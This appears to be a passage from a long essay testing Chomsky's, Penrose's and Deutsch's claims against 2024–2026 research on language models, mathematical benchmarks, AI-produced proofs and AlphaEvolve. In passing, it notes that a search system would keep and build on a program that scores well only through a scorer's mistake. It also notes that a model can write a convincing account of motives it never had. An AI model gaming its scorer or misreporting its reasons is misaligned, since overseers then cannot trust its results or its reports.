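All of Kallini's languages came from English. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the method with English, Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways: a fixed shuffle, a swap of neighbouring tokens, a swap of the first and third tokens, partial reversal, full reversal, and a marker placed three tokens after the verb. Then they trained GPT-2 on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each version and compared the perplexity curves.

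The natural language was easier on average in only 28 of the 54 comparisons. A fair coin tossed 54 times would give a split at least this uneven 89% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a preference. In many cases the curves for the natural and altered versions were nearly identical. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder. But with full reversal, and with the first and third tokens swapped, the natural version was no easier for the network in seven of the nine languages.

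Ziv and colleagues also found that the natural languages as a group were not easier than the impossible ones. Every version of Russian and Italian, including the natural one, had higher perplexity than all the impossible versions of the other seven languages. This second test is less convincing than the first, because perplexity also depends on how many different word forms a language has. Ziv and colleagues accept that their way of splitting text into tokens may have put languages with many word forms at a disadvantage, though they don't expect this to affect comparisons between two versions of the same language.

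Counting wins and losses also has a weakness, because a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. Ziv and colleagues report 81 hours of computing at about an hour per run, which would cover one run for each of their 81 datasets. With one run each, chance could easily determine which of two nearly identical curves is lower. The result is still hard to dismiss, because a strong, general preference for human languages in transformers should have shown up in far more than half of the comparisons.

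The two teams disagree even about English, which Kallini's networks learned better than reversed English and Ziv's learned worse. The experiments used different text sources, tokens and training schedules, and Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could change the result. They add that a preference this fragile would be a poor explanation of why no human language looks like reversed English. That seems right, since biases that shape every known language ought to survive a change of training schedule.

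Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions. Kallini and Potts cite 2025 studies by Xiulin Yang and colleagues and by Tianyang Xu and colleagues that largely agree with the 2024 results. Xu's group, which studied implausible rather than impossible languages, warned that errors in their altered text might explain some or all of the differences they found.

### Negation by counting words

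Chomsky's favourite examples of impossible rules concern negation, and Wang and Ma tested one in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026). They added NOT to the beginning of sentences with an even number of words and to the end of sentences with an odd number. "The horse has enjoyed the school" has six words and becomes "NOT The horse has enjoyed the school". "The girl is given cats" has five and becomes "The girl is given cats NOT". They also reversed whole sentences. They trained GPT-2 small both on 10,000 simple program-generated sentences and on BabyLM.

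| Training text | Loss with NOT added, relative to English | Loss with sentences reversed, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 1.96 times (1.63) | 2.19 times (1.81) |
| BabyLM | 0.97 to 1.04 times | 1.26 to 1.33 times |

The brackets give the final losses, which imply a loss of about 0.83 for ordinary English. Both impossible languages were clearly harder on the simple sentences, but only the reversed language was clearly harder on BabyLM, which is much closer to what people say and write. The negation rule made almost no difference there, although it is the more interesting of the two because it leaves the rest of English intact.

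Wang and Ma warn that they can't draw formal statistical conclusions because they trained only one network per condition. Another run might give different ratios. Their comparison text also seems to have been ordinary English with no added NOT. An extra token that is easy to predict lowers the average loss, so a ratio close to 1 could hide some difficulty with the rule. Kallini's experiments avoid this problem because the comparison text also contained the marker.

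Wang and Ma also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which showed hardly any difference between English and the impossible languages on either set of sentences. This fits what Mitchell and Bowers found in 2020. Chomsky's claim may therefore have been fair for recurrent networks, but he was wrong to extend it to every language model "by design", because a network's design affects which languages it learns easily.

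### What a network learns from as much text as a child

Models trained on BabyLM also provide a fairer test of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus than large chatbots do. BabyLM contains about 9.7 million sentences, somewhat more than twice Johnson's estimate for a child.

Researchers often test a model's grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%. According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), models trained on child-sized amounts of text can do well on such tests, but the usual tests don't cover the biases children rely on to learn words.

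A good average score on sentence pairs doesn't show that a network has learned structure-dependent rules. Kallini's third experiment doesn't show this either, because the subject came right before the verb in the test sentences, so a network could pass by using the nearest noun.

A harder test is Chomsky's own example, turning a sentence such as "The man who is tall is happy" into a question. In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the right rule, based on phrases, and the wrong one, based on word order. The networks learned the word-order rule. Futrell and Mahowald report that Kabir Ahuja and colleagues have since used the same examples with a more realistic training objective, and that their networks learned the phrase-based rule. Pereira had no such demonstration when he suggested that a general preference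 for compact descriptions might be enough.

It shows that a network can prefer the right rule without a built-in grammar, but not that the speech a child hears would be enough to learn it. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested this in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) by training networks on transcripts of adults talking to children. Both transformers and recurrent networks predicted this speech well, but they formed questions in a way that fitted the wrong rule better than the right one.

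*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), by Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir, describes another gap. English speakers accept "I know which book Mary bought and Sue read" but not "I know which book Mary bought and Sue read the letter". If "which book" is the object of the first verb, it must also be the object of the second. Sentences with this pattern are rare, and networks trained on roughly as much text as a child receives did not learn it adequately. When the researchers added more examples to the text, one of the networks improved considerably. They conclude that the network could learn the pattern but that the normal text contained too little evidence for it, in line with Chomsky's argument.

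These are the best results for Chomsky in this debate. They don't prove that children have an innate grammar, because children also see what people are talking about, hear their intonation and get answers when they speak, while a network trained on transcripts has none of this. But anyone who thinks general learning is enough for a child now has to say which of these sources supplies the missing evidence, or build a network that succeeds without them.

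### Giving a network a bias before it learns English

If human learners start with something that transformers lack, researchers can try to supply it. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* with Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, about eight times as many as GPT-2 small. They first trained it for 500 steps on wordless strings of brackets and grammatical labels. The strings had three features that Chomsky's more recent theory assigns to human grammar: phrases nested inside phrases, agreement between distant elements, and elements that have moved and left a trace. They then trained the model for 25,000 steps on ordinary web text.

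The preparation saved about 7,650 ordinary steps, a net saving of 29% after subtracting the 500 extra steps. It didn't improve the model's final grammar score on BLiMP, which was 75.5% with preparation and 75.8% without. Mita and colleagues also tested the model on impossible languages and found it was more resistant to learning reversed text than a model prepared with a rival method. They regard this as a human-like bias.

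The rival method used 64 kinds of bracket that all have to close but may cross one another, as in "( [ ) ]". These mathematical sequences have no grammatical categories, yet the method also saved 29%. Simple nested brackets saved nothing. So a useful head start doesn't have to be specific to language, which Pereira suspected and Chomsky denies. Neither head start brings language models close to learning from as little text as children do, since the models usually need many times as much.

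### Whether models can explain the rules of syntax

In 2023 Chomsky and his colleagues also wrote that the programs could not explain the rules of English syntax. GPT-4 named a broken rule for Harnad, and later models can do more. *Large Linguistic Models*, by Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes, tested several models on the work of a linguist, such as drawing tree diagrams of sentences and working out the rules that govern a language's sounds. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others. Beguš and his colleagues suspect that its chain of thought made the difference, and drawing a tree does take many steps in which partial results help.

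In 2025, a group led by Elliot Murphy asked models to imagine that "glart" can mean both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The group took leading models' failures on questions like this as evidence that the models miss basic principles of language. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer themselves. When they tried the question on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy's group had intended, with the caveat that the answer could change if "glart" reversed the roles in English "please", so that its subject was the one pleased.

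Futrell and Mahowald don't recommend judging models by single prompts. They also doubt that asking a model about a sentence measures its knowledge of grammar, because it may use quite different mechanisms to answer the question than to write a sentence. The success of these models refutes the prediction that programs can't explain syntax, but we can learn little from it about how they produce grammatical sentences, and nothing about how children do.

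### Acquiring grammar, learning like a human and explaining language

The least doubtful claim is that models acquire some grammar. Futrell and Mahowald trace the doubts to Chomsky's 1957 argument about word tables, from which people infer that a system trained on strings of words can only represent strings of words. They reply that, by the same reasoning, people who learn language from sound could only represent sounds. Researchers who change the numbers inside a network and watch the output, as in Kallini's third experiment, also find representations of phrases, some of which carry over from one language to another. Futrell and Mahowald accept that these representations can be wrong and don't always generalise as people do. Katzir and Danny Fox object that the models still don't separate what is correct from what is likely, a distinction any theory of grammar has to make.

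The evidence that language models share human learning biases is weaker and more mixed. GPT-2 has some preferences that suit human language, chiefly for keeping related words close together, but nobody has shown that it prefers rules based on phrases to rules based on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald argue that learners may have many soft preferences, some useful well beyond language, instead of a fixed list of permitted grammars. This is a reasonable hypothesis about children, but a network's success can't confirm it if the network needs more text than a child or fails to learn rules that children learn.

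Kallini and Potts propose making the networks more like people. Many current models have effectively perfect memory for long stretches of text, and a network with a worse memory might rely more on nearby words, as people do. Researchers could then check whether such a network separates possible from impossible languages more sharply. The plan addresses part of Chomsky's complaint, because it treats a failure to separate the two as a fault to correct.

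To explain human language, someone would also have to show that people and networks have the same biases for the same reasons. Futrell and Mahowald don't claim this. They think linguistic theory is still the best account of what speakers know. They also think models are useful for comparison, as a biologist studying how dolphins catch prey could learn from sharks, which do it differently. They are closer to Chomsky on this point than the tone of the debate suggests, although he saw no use in comparing people with models.

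Hardly any of this research addresses scale. Researchers have to train a new network for every language and every repetition, so they use small ones. Kallini's networks each took about a day to train, or about 1,800 hours in total, and GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as each of them. Wang and Ma expect that much larger models would master impossible languages through sheer memory. If they are right, the gap that Kallini and colleagues found between possible and impossible languages will shrink as models grow, and Chomsky's claim that models learn both with equal ease will become more accurate.

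## 2024 to 2026: mathematical results and Penrose's claim about understanding

Penrose's expectations about machines concern results, so they are easier to check against the largest models than Chomsky's claim about impossible languages. He considers mathematics the clearest case of understanding that no computer can have, and he expected machines to fail at problems that require such understanding. He has also argued from chess, where anyone who knows the rules can judge an example.

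### A drawn position that engines scored as lost

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position that Penrose had composed to defeat computers. White has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but everything except the bishops is jammed together on one side of the board and cannot move. All three bishops are on dark squares, so they cannot attack White's king and pawns, which are all on light squares. White can therefore keep the king on light squares and claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. White can go wrong only by moving a pawn, for example to capture a rook, because that lets Black's pieces out.

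Penrose wrote that a chess computer "just assumes a black win", whereas people quickly see that this is wrong (quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White*, 2020). He was right about the engines of the day. Fritz put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 24.91, according to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017).

These engines searched a tree of possible moves and scored the positions at the end of the search largely by counting pieces. On the usual scale, a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop three. Black's extra pieces are therefore worth 29 pawns, which is close to both scores. The count does not reflect that the queen and rooks will never move. The Institute had run Fritz to a depth of 20 moves, which is too shallow for the fifty-move rule to matter.

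The Institute said that the three bishops force a computer into a search that exceeds all the computing power on Earth. There are enough possible move sequences for that to be true, but most of them lead to the same few positions. Three bishops can stand on the 32 dark squares in at most 4,960 ways and the king can stand on at most 32 light squares, which gives fewer than 160,000 arrangements. A laptop could check them all in seconds and confirm that Black never gives check. So the position was too hard for a search through move sequences, but it didn't require anything that a computer cannot do.

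Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, points out that an engine playing White easily holds the draw even though it scores the position as hopeless. He thought a better test was a position in which White can draw only by giving up still more material, because engines chose the wrong move there and lost. Humans can also misjudge blocked positions. One of Friedel's readers mentioned a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford in which the side shut in behind a wall of pawns can break out and win. Another reader thought most people would wrongly call it a draw.

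### What later engines did with it

In 2017, some chess engines could already find the draw with a little help. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, a user stepped an engine forwards and backwards through some moves, and it then scored the position as exactly level in under two minutes. Another participant thought a program could easily detect such positions, but that the extra work would weaken it in ordinary games.

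DeepMind's *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested chess engines more thoroughly, on 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them and other blocked positions. An engine passed if its estimate of the result, after searching, was close enough to the true result. With two minutes per move, the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading free engine, passed on 30% of the positions and the 2022 version on 42%. Crystal, a variant of Stockfish with added code for detecting blocked positions, passed on 54%.

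The DeepMind researchers also tested AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. A version with a short training run passed the test on fewer than 4% of the positions. They then started half of its practice games from puzzle positions, without giving it any solutions, and its pass rate rose to 96%. When they also varied how close the practice games were to the fifty-move limit, the rate rose to 100%. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that there was "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in these positions, which had simply never come up in AlphaZero's own games.

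The same study found that this learning was narrow. AlphaZero passed the test on 88% of positions it had not practised if it had practised similar ones. But when the researchers removed Penrose's 2017 position and all its variations from the practice games, it passed on only 12% of them. A person who has seen one set of trapped pieces can usually recognise another, so this result supports Penrose's view that the program lacked a general insight. It doesn't rule out a program that has this insight. A larger team of AlphaZero players, trained to play in different styles and without any practice on the puzzles, solved two of the Penrose positions.

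### Research problems with known answers

Unpublished mathematical problems are a harder test than chess, because a critic could say that a chess engine's programmers or training prepared it for that one task. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, originally consisted of 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote the problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. The model can use a computer and submits a definite answer, such as a number, which a program can check.

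GPT-5 Pro once held the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 with 13%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for the later GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*.

The last score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven others. A model can't score 98% on a test with that many faulty problems, and some of the earlier models may have lost marks unfairly. But errors in 19 problems can't explain a rise from 13% to 98%.

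OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro hadn't memorised the answers, but it isn't evidence either way about Astra.

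The test gives full marks for the right number, even if the model guessed part of the argument or inferred a pattern from small cases. Penrose's claim is about seeing that something must be true, so proofs are better evidence than numerical answers.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Companies that announce proofs by their models rarely say how many other problems the models failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to address these omissions in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents a test of 68 conjectures. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from the open problems associated with Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing such problems. He included only conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

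Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Each model worked without human guidance or internet access but had an offline library of mathematical papers up to 2022. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none.

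Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. It settled three more conjectures, for a total of five, but the computing cost over $220,000. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed. These results show what the model can do with more money, but the first set gives a fairer idea of how often it succeeds.

One of the five results concerns a question that Erdős raised in 1931. The question is how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of 2 meet this condition, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 1 to 15 exactly once. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also meet it, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

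The fraction is 50% in the first of these examples and about 44% in the second. Before Astra, mathematicians had brought it down to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. It succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

The solution did not exist in the literature, so the model can't have memorised it. It may still have combined known methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an old technique can solve even a famous problem. They also note that the test may underestimate the models, since a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget before writing it all out in Lean.

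### Navier–Stokes, Riemann and the state of the checks

The most famous results come from less controlled conditions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Week's *Proof* reports that the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time. One of the problems is to determine whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had proved that it can.

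OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the model found the proof. In the successful group, about 10,000 copies of the model worked simultaneously and exchanged messages, reaching a proof after 88 hours. Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when a related problem was solved, and used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. Nobody at OpenAI claims to have supplied the argument, but people decided where to concentrate the effort. Two mathematicians working on related equations, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had kept drafts in an OpenAI tool. OpenAI denies that its staff or the model saw them.

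The model produced about 130 billion tokens of output to get the 166-page proof, which is far too few for literal brute force, or trying every string in turn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible strings of just three tokens, and 130 billion tokens would cover about one in 3,000 of them. So although some critics called the process brute force, the model must have had some way to separate promising ideas from hopeless ones. That is at least part of what mathematicians mean by insight, though they need far fewer attempts.

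More claims followed, and mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people can hardly follow. Two Hindustan Times articles, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, report how far outsiders had been able to check the main claims by November.

| Claim | Announced | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed with an outside force on the fluid | 8 September | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the one in the paper |
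| Kakeya conjecture, on the space needed to turn a needle, in every dimension | 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how slow certain algorithms must be | 26 October | The same |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis | 26 October | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it |
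| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Two Lean organisations certified it, but nobody has read it in full |
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed without an outside force | 20 November | Outsiders can't check it without a missing data file |

The entry on the first Navier–Stokes proof comes from a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its model may have found two. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but is not rushing its review. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

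Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone has typed in, so a person has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* says that no outsider had reported doing so. But the newspaper's other article quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certify both the Lean statement and the proof. That explicit certification is better evidence than the first article's report that there was none.

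Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, so Claude did not work alone. The small Erdős test is therefore the best evidence of what a model can do without help, and the Riemann proof of how far it can go with help. Both contradict the expectation that machines could not contribute to mathematics at this level.

### Why no list of theorems refutes the argument from Gödel

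None of this contradicts Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. Penrose compares everything an ideal mathematician could establish with everything a given program could prove, and we can infer very little about either from a finite list of theorems. For example, once people know the proofs, a trivial program can print them all, but that doesn't show that the program can do whatever a mathematician can.

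Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from a fixed set of axioms and rules, so it is a formal system of the kind Gödel described. If Lean's system is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. A model that settled every open problem in Lean would still be working within one formal system. Human mathematicians almost always work within such systems too, so their published theorems don't show that they can do mathematics that no machine can.

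The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about. It was also Koellner's example of how hard it can be to tell whether a formal system is consistent. If the new proof is correct, a person working with a machine has now settled that case by an ordinary proof from stronger axioms. This doesn't show that either the person or the machine could do the same for every system.

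### Adding one consistency statement after another

A more direct test might be to ask a model to reason beyond the axioms it starts with. A model that accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic as true should also accept that they are consistent, because true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. The axioms alone can't prove their own consistency. Adding it as a new axiom gives a stronger system, and the same reasoning applies to that system.

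| System | Axioms | A true statement it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | Peano arithmetic | S₀ is consistent |
| S₁ | S₀ and "S₀ is consistent" | S₁ is consistent |
| S₂ | S₁ and "S₁ is consistent" | S₂ is consistent |
| S_ω | Everything in S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on | S_ω is consistent |
| S_ω+1 | S_ω and "S_ω is consistent" | S_ω+1 is consistent |

The finite steps require no special insight once someone has noticed the pattern, because a short program can print the new axiom for every whole number. The step to S_ω requires a reasoner to treat the whole endless series as one system, but a programmer can add that step too. The series then continues through S_ω+2 and S_ω+3 to a second limit, and a more general rule can generate many limits at once.

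A model's agreement with each step doesn't show that it understands anything, since a one-line program can print "Peano arithmetic is consistent." If the model explains that true axioms can't contradict one another, it gives the same reason a person would. But that reason is in textbooks, so the explanation doesn't establish whether the model understands it.

The difficulty comes later, when the reasoner has to describe stages that its existing rules don't name. A description of a stage is in effect a program that lists the earlier stages, and it must never lead back to the stage it describes. If it did, the system would contain a statement of its own consistency and could prove it, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So before adding an axiom at a new stage, the reasoner needs to know that the description doesn't lead back to that stage.

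Turing showed in 1939 that for any calculation that never stops, there is a description of a stage just after the first infinite one at which the system proves that the calculation never stops. He obtained the description by writing a program that lists the proper stages for as long as the calculation keeps running and loops back on itself if the calculation stops. Knowing that the description is safe therefore requires already knowing that the calculation never stops, so the result does not provide a method for discovering every true P-sentence.

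No program can recognise all the safe descriptions without also accepting some unsafe ones. If people could do this, Penrose would be right that they surpass every machine, but nobody has shown that they can. Given a complicated enough description, a mathematician looks for a proof that it is safe, as a program would, and may not find one. People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his system for the foundations of arithmetic were true, but the system turned out to be inconsistent, as Hanson pointed out in a 1991 reply to Penrose cited by Slebioda (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.

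So a person and a machine can both advance some way through this series, but both eventually reach stages whose correctness they can't establish. Language models haven't changed the argument about an ideal mathematician, who never reaches such a stage.

### What Penrose could reply

Penrose's forecast that machines would lack insight in practice has fared much worse than his logical argument. He could still reply that correct output is not the same as understanding. Slebioda reports Penrose's view that understanding a rule means being conscious of why it is true, and that this allows people to go beyond the rules they have been following. On this view, a model might prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding anything about prime numbers.

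The proof gives this reply some support, because if a mathematician can have a correct proof without understanding it, a machine can too. Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert on the parts that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". James Maynard of the University of Oxford is almost certain that the proof is correct, but said that mathematicians had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

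Finding a proof is different from having one, however. Lean can check 17 million lines without understanding them, because checking is mechanical. Penrose appealed to understanding to explain how mathematicians find proofs that mechanical rules would not lead them to. If Claude and Astra found their proofs without understanding, then understanding is not necessary for finding proofs, even of statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Penrose can't use mathematicians' success as evidence of a non-computable ability and also treat the same kind of success by machines as irrelevant.

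Penrose could limit his claim to tasks that machines have not yet done, such as explaining a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so that number theorists see why the hypothesis is true. This would be a testable prediction if he named the task in advance and accepted their judgement. He did something close to this with the chess position, which engines can now judge correctly.

Penrose could instead stop predicting that machines will fail and claim only that they are not conscious. The mathematical results don't count against that claim. But it would bring him close to position B in his own list, the view that a computer could simulate a mathematician without being aware of anything. He prefers position C, that even the simulation is impossible, but to support it he would have only the argument from Gödel and a theory of physics that nobody has yet found.

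## 2024 to 2026: new discoveries, unstated goals and Deutsch's claim about creativity

On 24 September 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked about Altman's favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch into the conversation live from Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. He asked whether that would make the model an AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch as replying, "I think it would, yes."

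### Whether the test is a concession

Deutsch argued in 2012 that nobody can define an AGI by its outputs, and in 2019 he wrote that such a program has no "fixed, testable criterion" of success. His answer to Altman is compatible with this position, though it looks like a change of mind. A definition would have to cover everything an AGI might do, and programmers could use it as a training target. Altman described a single achievement that would be enough, without specifying what the solution would look like. Deutsch also wrote in 2019 that people would know an AGI when they saw one.

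Deutsch also made a concession by accepting the test even though Altman stipulated that GPT-8's answer would still look "like a language model output" (the wording is from Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*). So he doesn't rule out a system just for being a language model, though he presumably doesn't expect one to pass. Three weeks earlier, in Sana's podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, he had said that language models roughly double his writing speed and are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI, an opinion he made refutable by agreeing to the test.

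In the podcast he had also described a different sign of AGI, which he said would be found in a book or paper rather than in a machine. It would be a theory of what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. The two answers are compatible if the theory would show that somebody knew how to build an AGI, while a solution to quantum gravity would show that somebody had built one. They might have done so without knowing how, since evolution produced people without a theory of intelligence.

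The story behind the solution seems to matter to Deutsch as much as the solution. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says people know that other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and he describes thinking as mainly a matter of choosing motivations. This part of the test is easy to fake because a language model can write a convincing account of almost anything, including motives it never had. If OpenAI's staff had told GPT-8 to work on quantum gravity, that instruction would be the true reason it worked on the problem, whatever motives it described. A record of the model's instructions and failed attempts would be much better evidence than its own account.

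It is also unclear who would decide that the problem was solved. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist notes that physicists already have elaborate candidate theories but no experiment that favours one of them. Einstein used general relativity to explain a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, of 43 arcseconds a century. Physicists also wanted a new prediction, and astronomers confirmed one, the bending of starlight, at an eclipse in 1919. A model might therefore produce the right theory years before anyone could confirm it.

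IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes something resembling a first attempt, an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published on 25 November 2026 after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens. The preprint covers only empty space without matter. It claims finite answers where calculations normally give infinite ones, and recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. Altman praised the perseverance, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems introduced by the AI, and Peter Woit, a mathematician and critic of string theory, called it a "publicity stunt". The theory wouldn't pass Altman's test even if it is correct, because a physicist worked on it throughout and physicists already expected the results listed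 so far.

To pass the test, a program would have to guess new explanations, criticise them, work out what it is trying to achieve when nobody has stated the goal, and choose its own problems. Deutsch thinks these four abilities belong together, but a program might have some without the others, and the evidence about each is very different.

### Guessing and testing with a fixed scorer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automates guessing and testing in a simple way. A person supplies a working program and a scorer, which is another program that runs any candidate and gives it a number. The system then repeats four steps:

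1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scorer runs the changed program.
4. The system adds the program and its score to the collection from which it picks the next examples.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single entries. The method taught in schools needs 64, and a method of the same general kind as AlphaEvolve's, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, needs 49. The saving grows when the method is used repeatedly to multiply much larger matrices block by block.

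The procedure resembles natural selection, but the language model uses its extensive knowledge of programming and mathematics to choose changes, and it can rewrite many lines at once. Deutsch objected that evolution has to move in small steps, each of which must survive. AlphaEvolve can take large steps, though it mostly builds on programs that already score well.

AlphaEvolve's proposals are conjectures in Popper's sense, since nothing in the earlier programs implies them. Its criticism is much more limited than a scientist's. A scientist who gets a bad result may decide that the guess was wrong, that the instrument was faulty or that the question was a poor one, but AlphaEvolve can only reject the guess. If a program scores well because of a mistake in the scorer, the system keeps it and builds on it until a person notices.

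This matters less in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is also a fixed scorer, but mathematicians rarely want to revise its rules. It also leaves a program free to use any mathematical idea, because a proof may draw on any branch of the subject. Deutsch's claim that a fixed objective works by excluding ideas therefore fits a chess engine much better than a system that searches for proofs.

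Nobody has a comparable scorer for explanations of nature. Accurate prediction isn't enough, as an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues illustrates. Zhang (2026) describes it in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*. The researchers gave data from several simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, to a model of orbital mechanics. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of finding the law of gravity it came up with a different wrong law for each system. By Deutsch's standard these are bad explanations, because a law that can change from one system to the next is as easy to vary as Persephone's reasons for going to the underworld.

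Mullainathan is more impressed by what AI has done in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture Erdős had made 80 years earlier, which Mullainathan called a real conceptual advance. He said the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. But he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein, who made a connection that seemed to come from nowhere.

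That is a difference of degree. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that many human discoveries also combine existing facts in ways nobody had recognised. If combining known ideas is creative when people do it, it is also creative when a program does it. By that standard, the mathematical results are evidence of new conjectures. They are weaker evidence of new explanations, since a proof can show that something is true without showing why.

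### The dispute over an enzyme

Outside mathematics, it is often hard to tell whether a person or an AI made the guess. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported, in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (September 2026), that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

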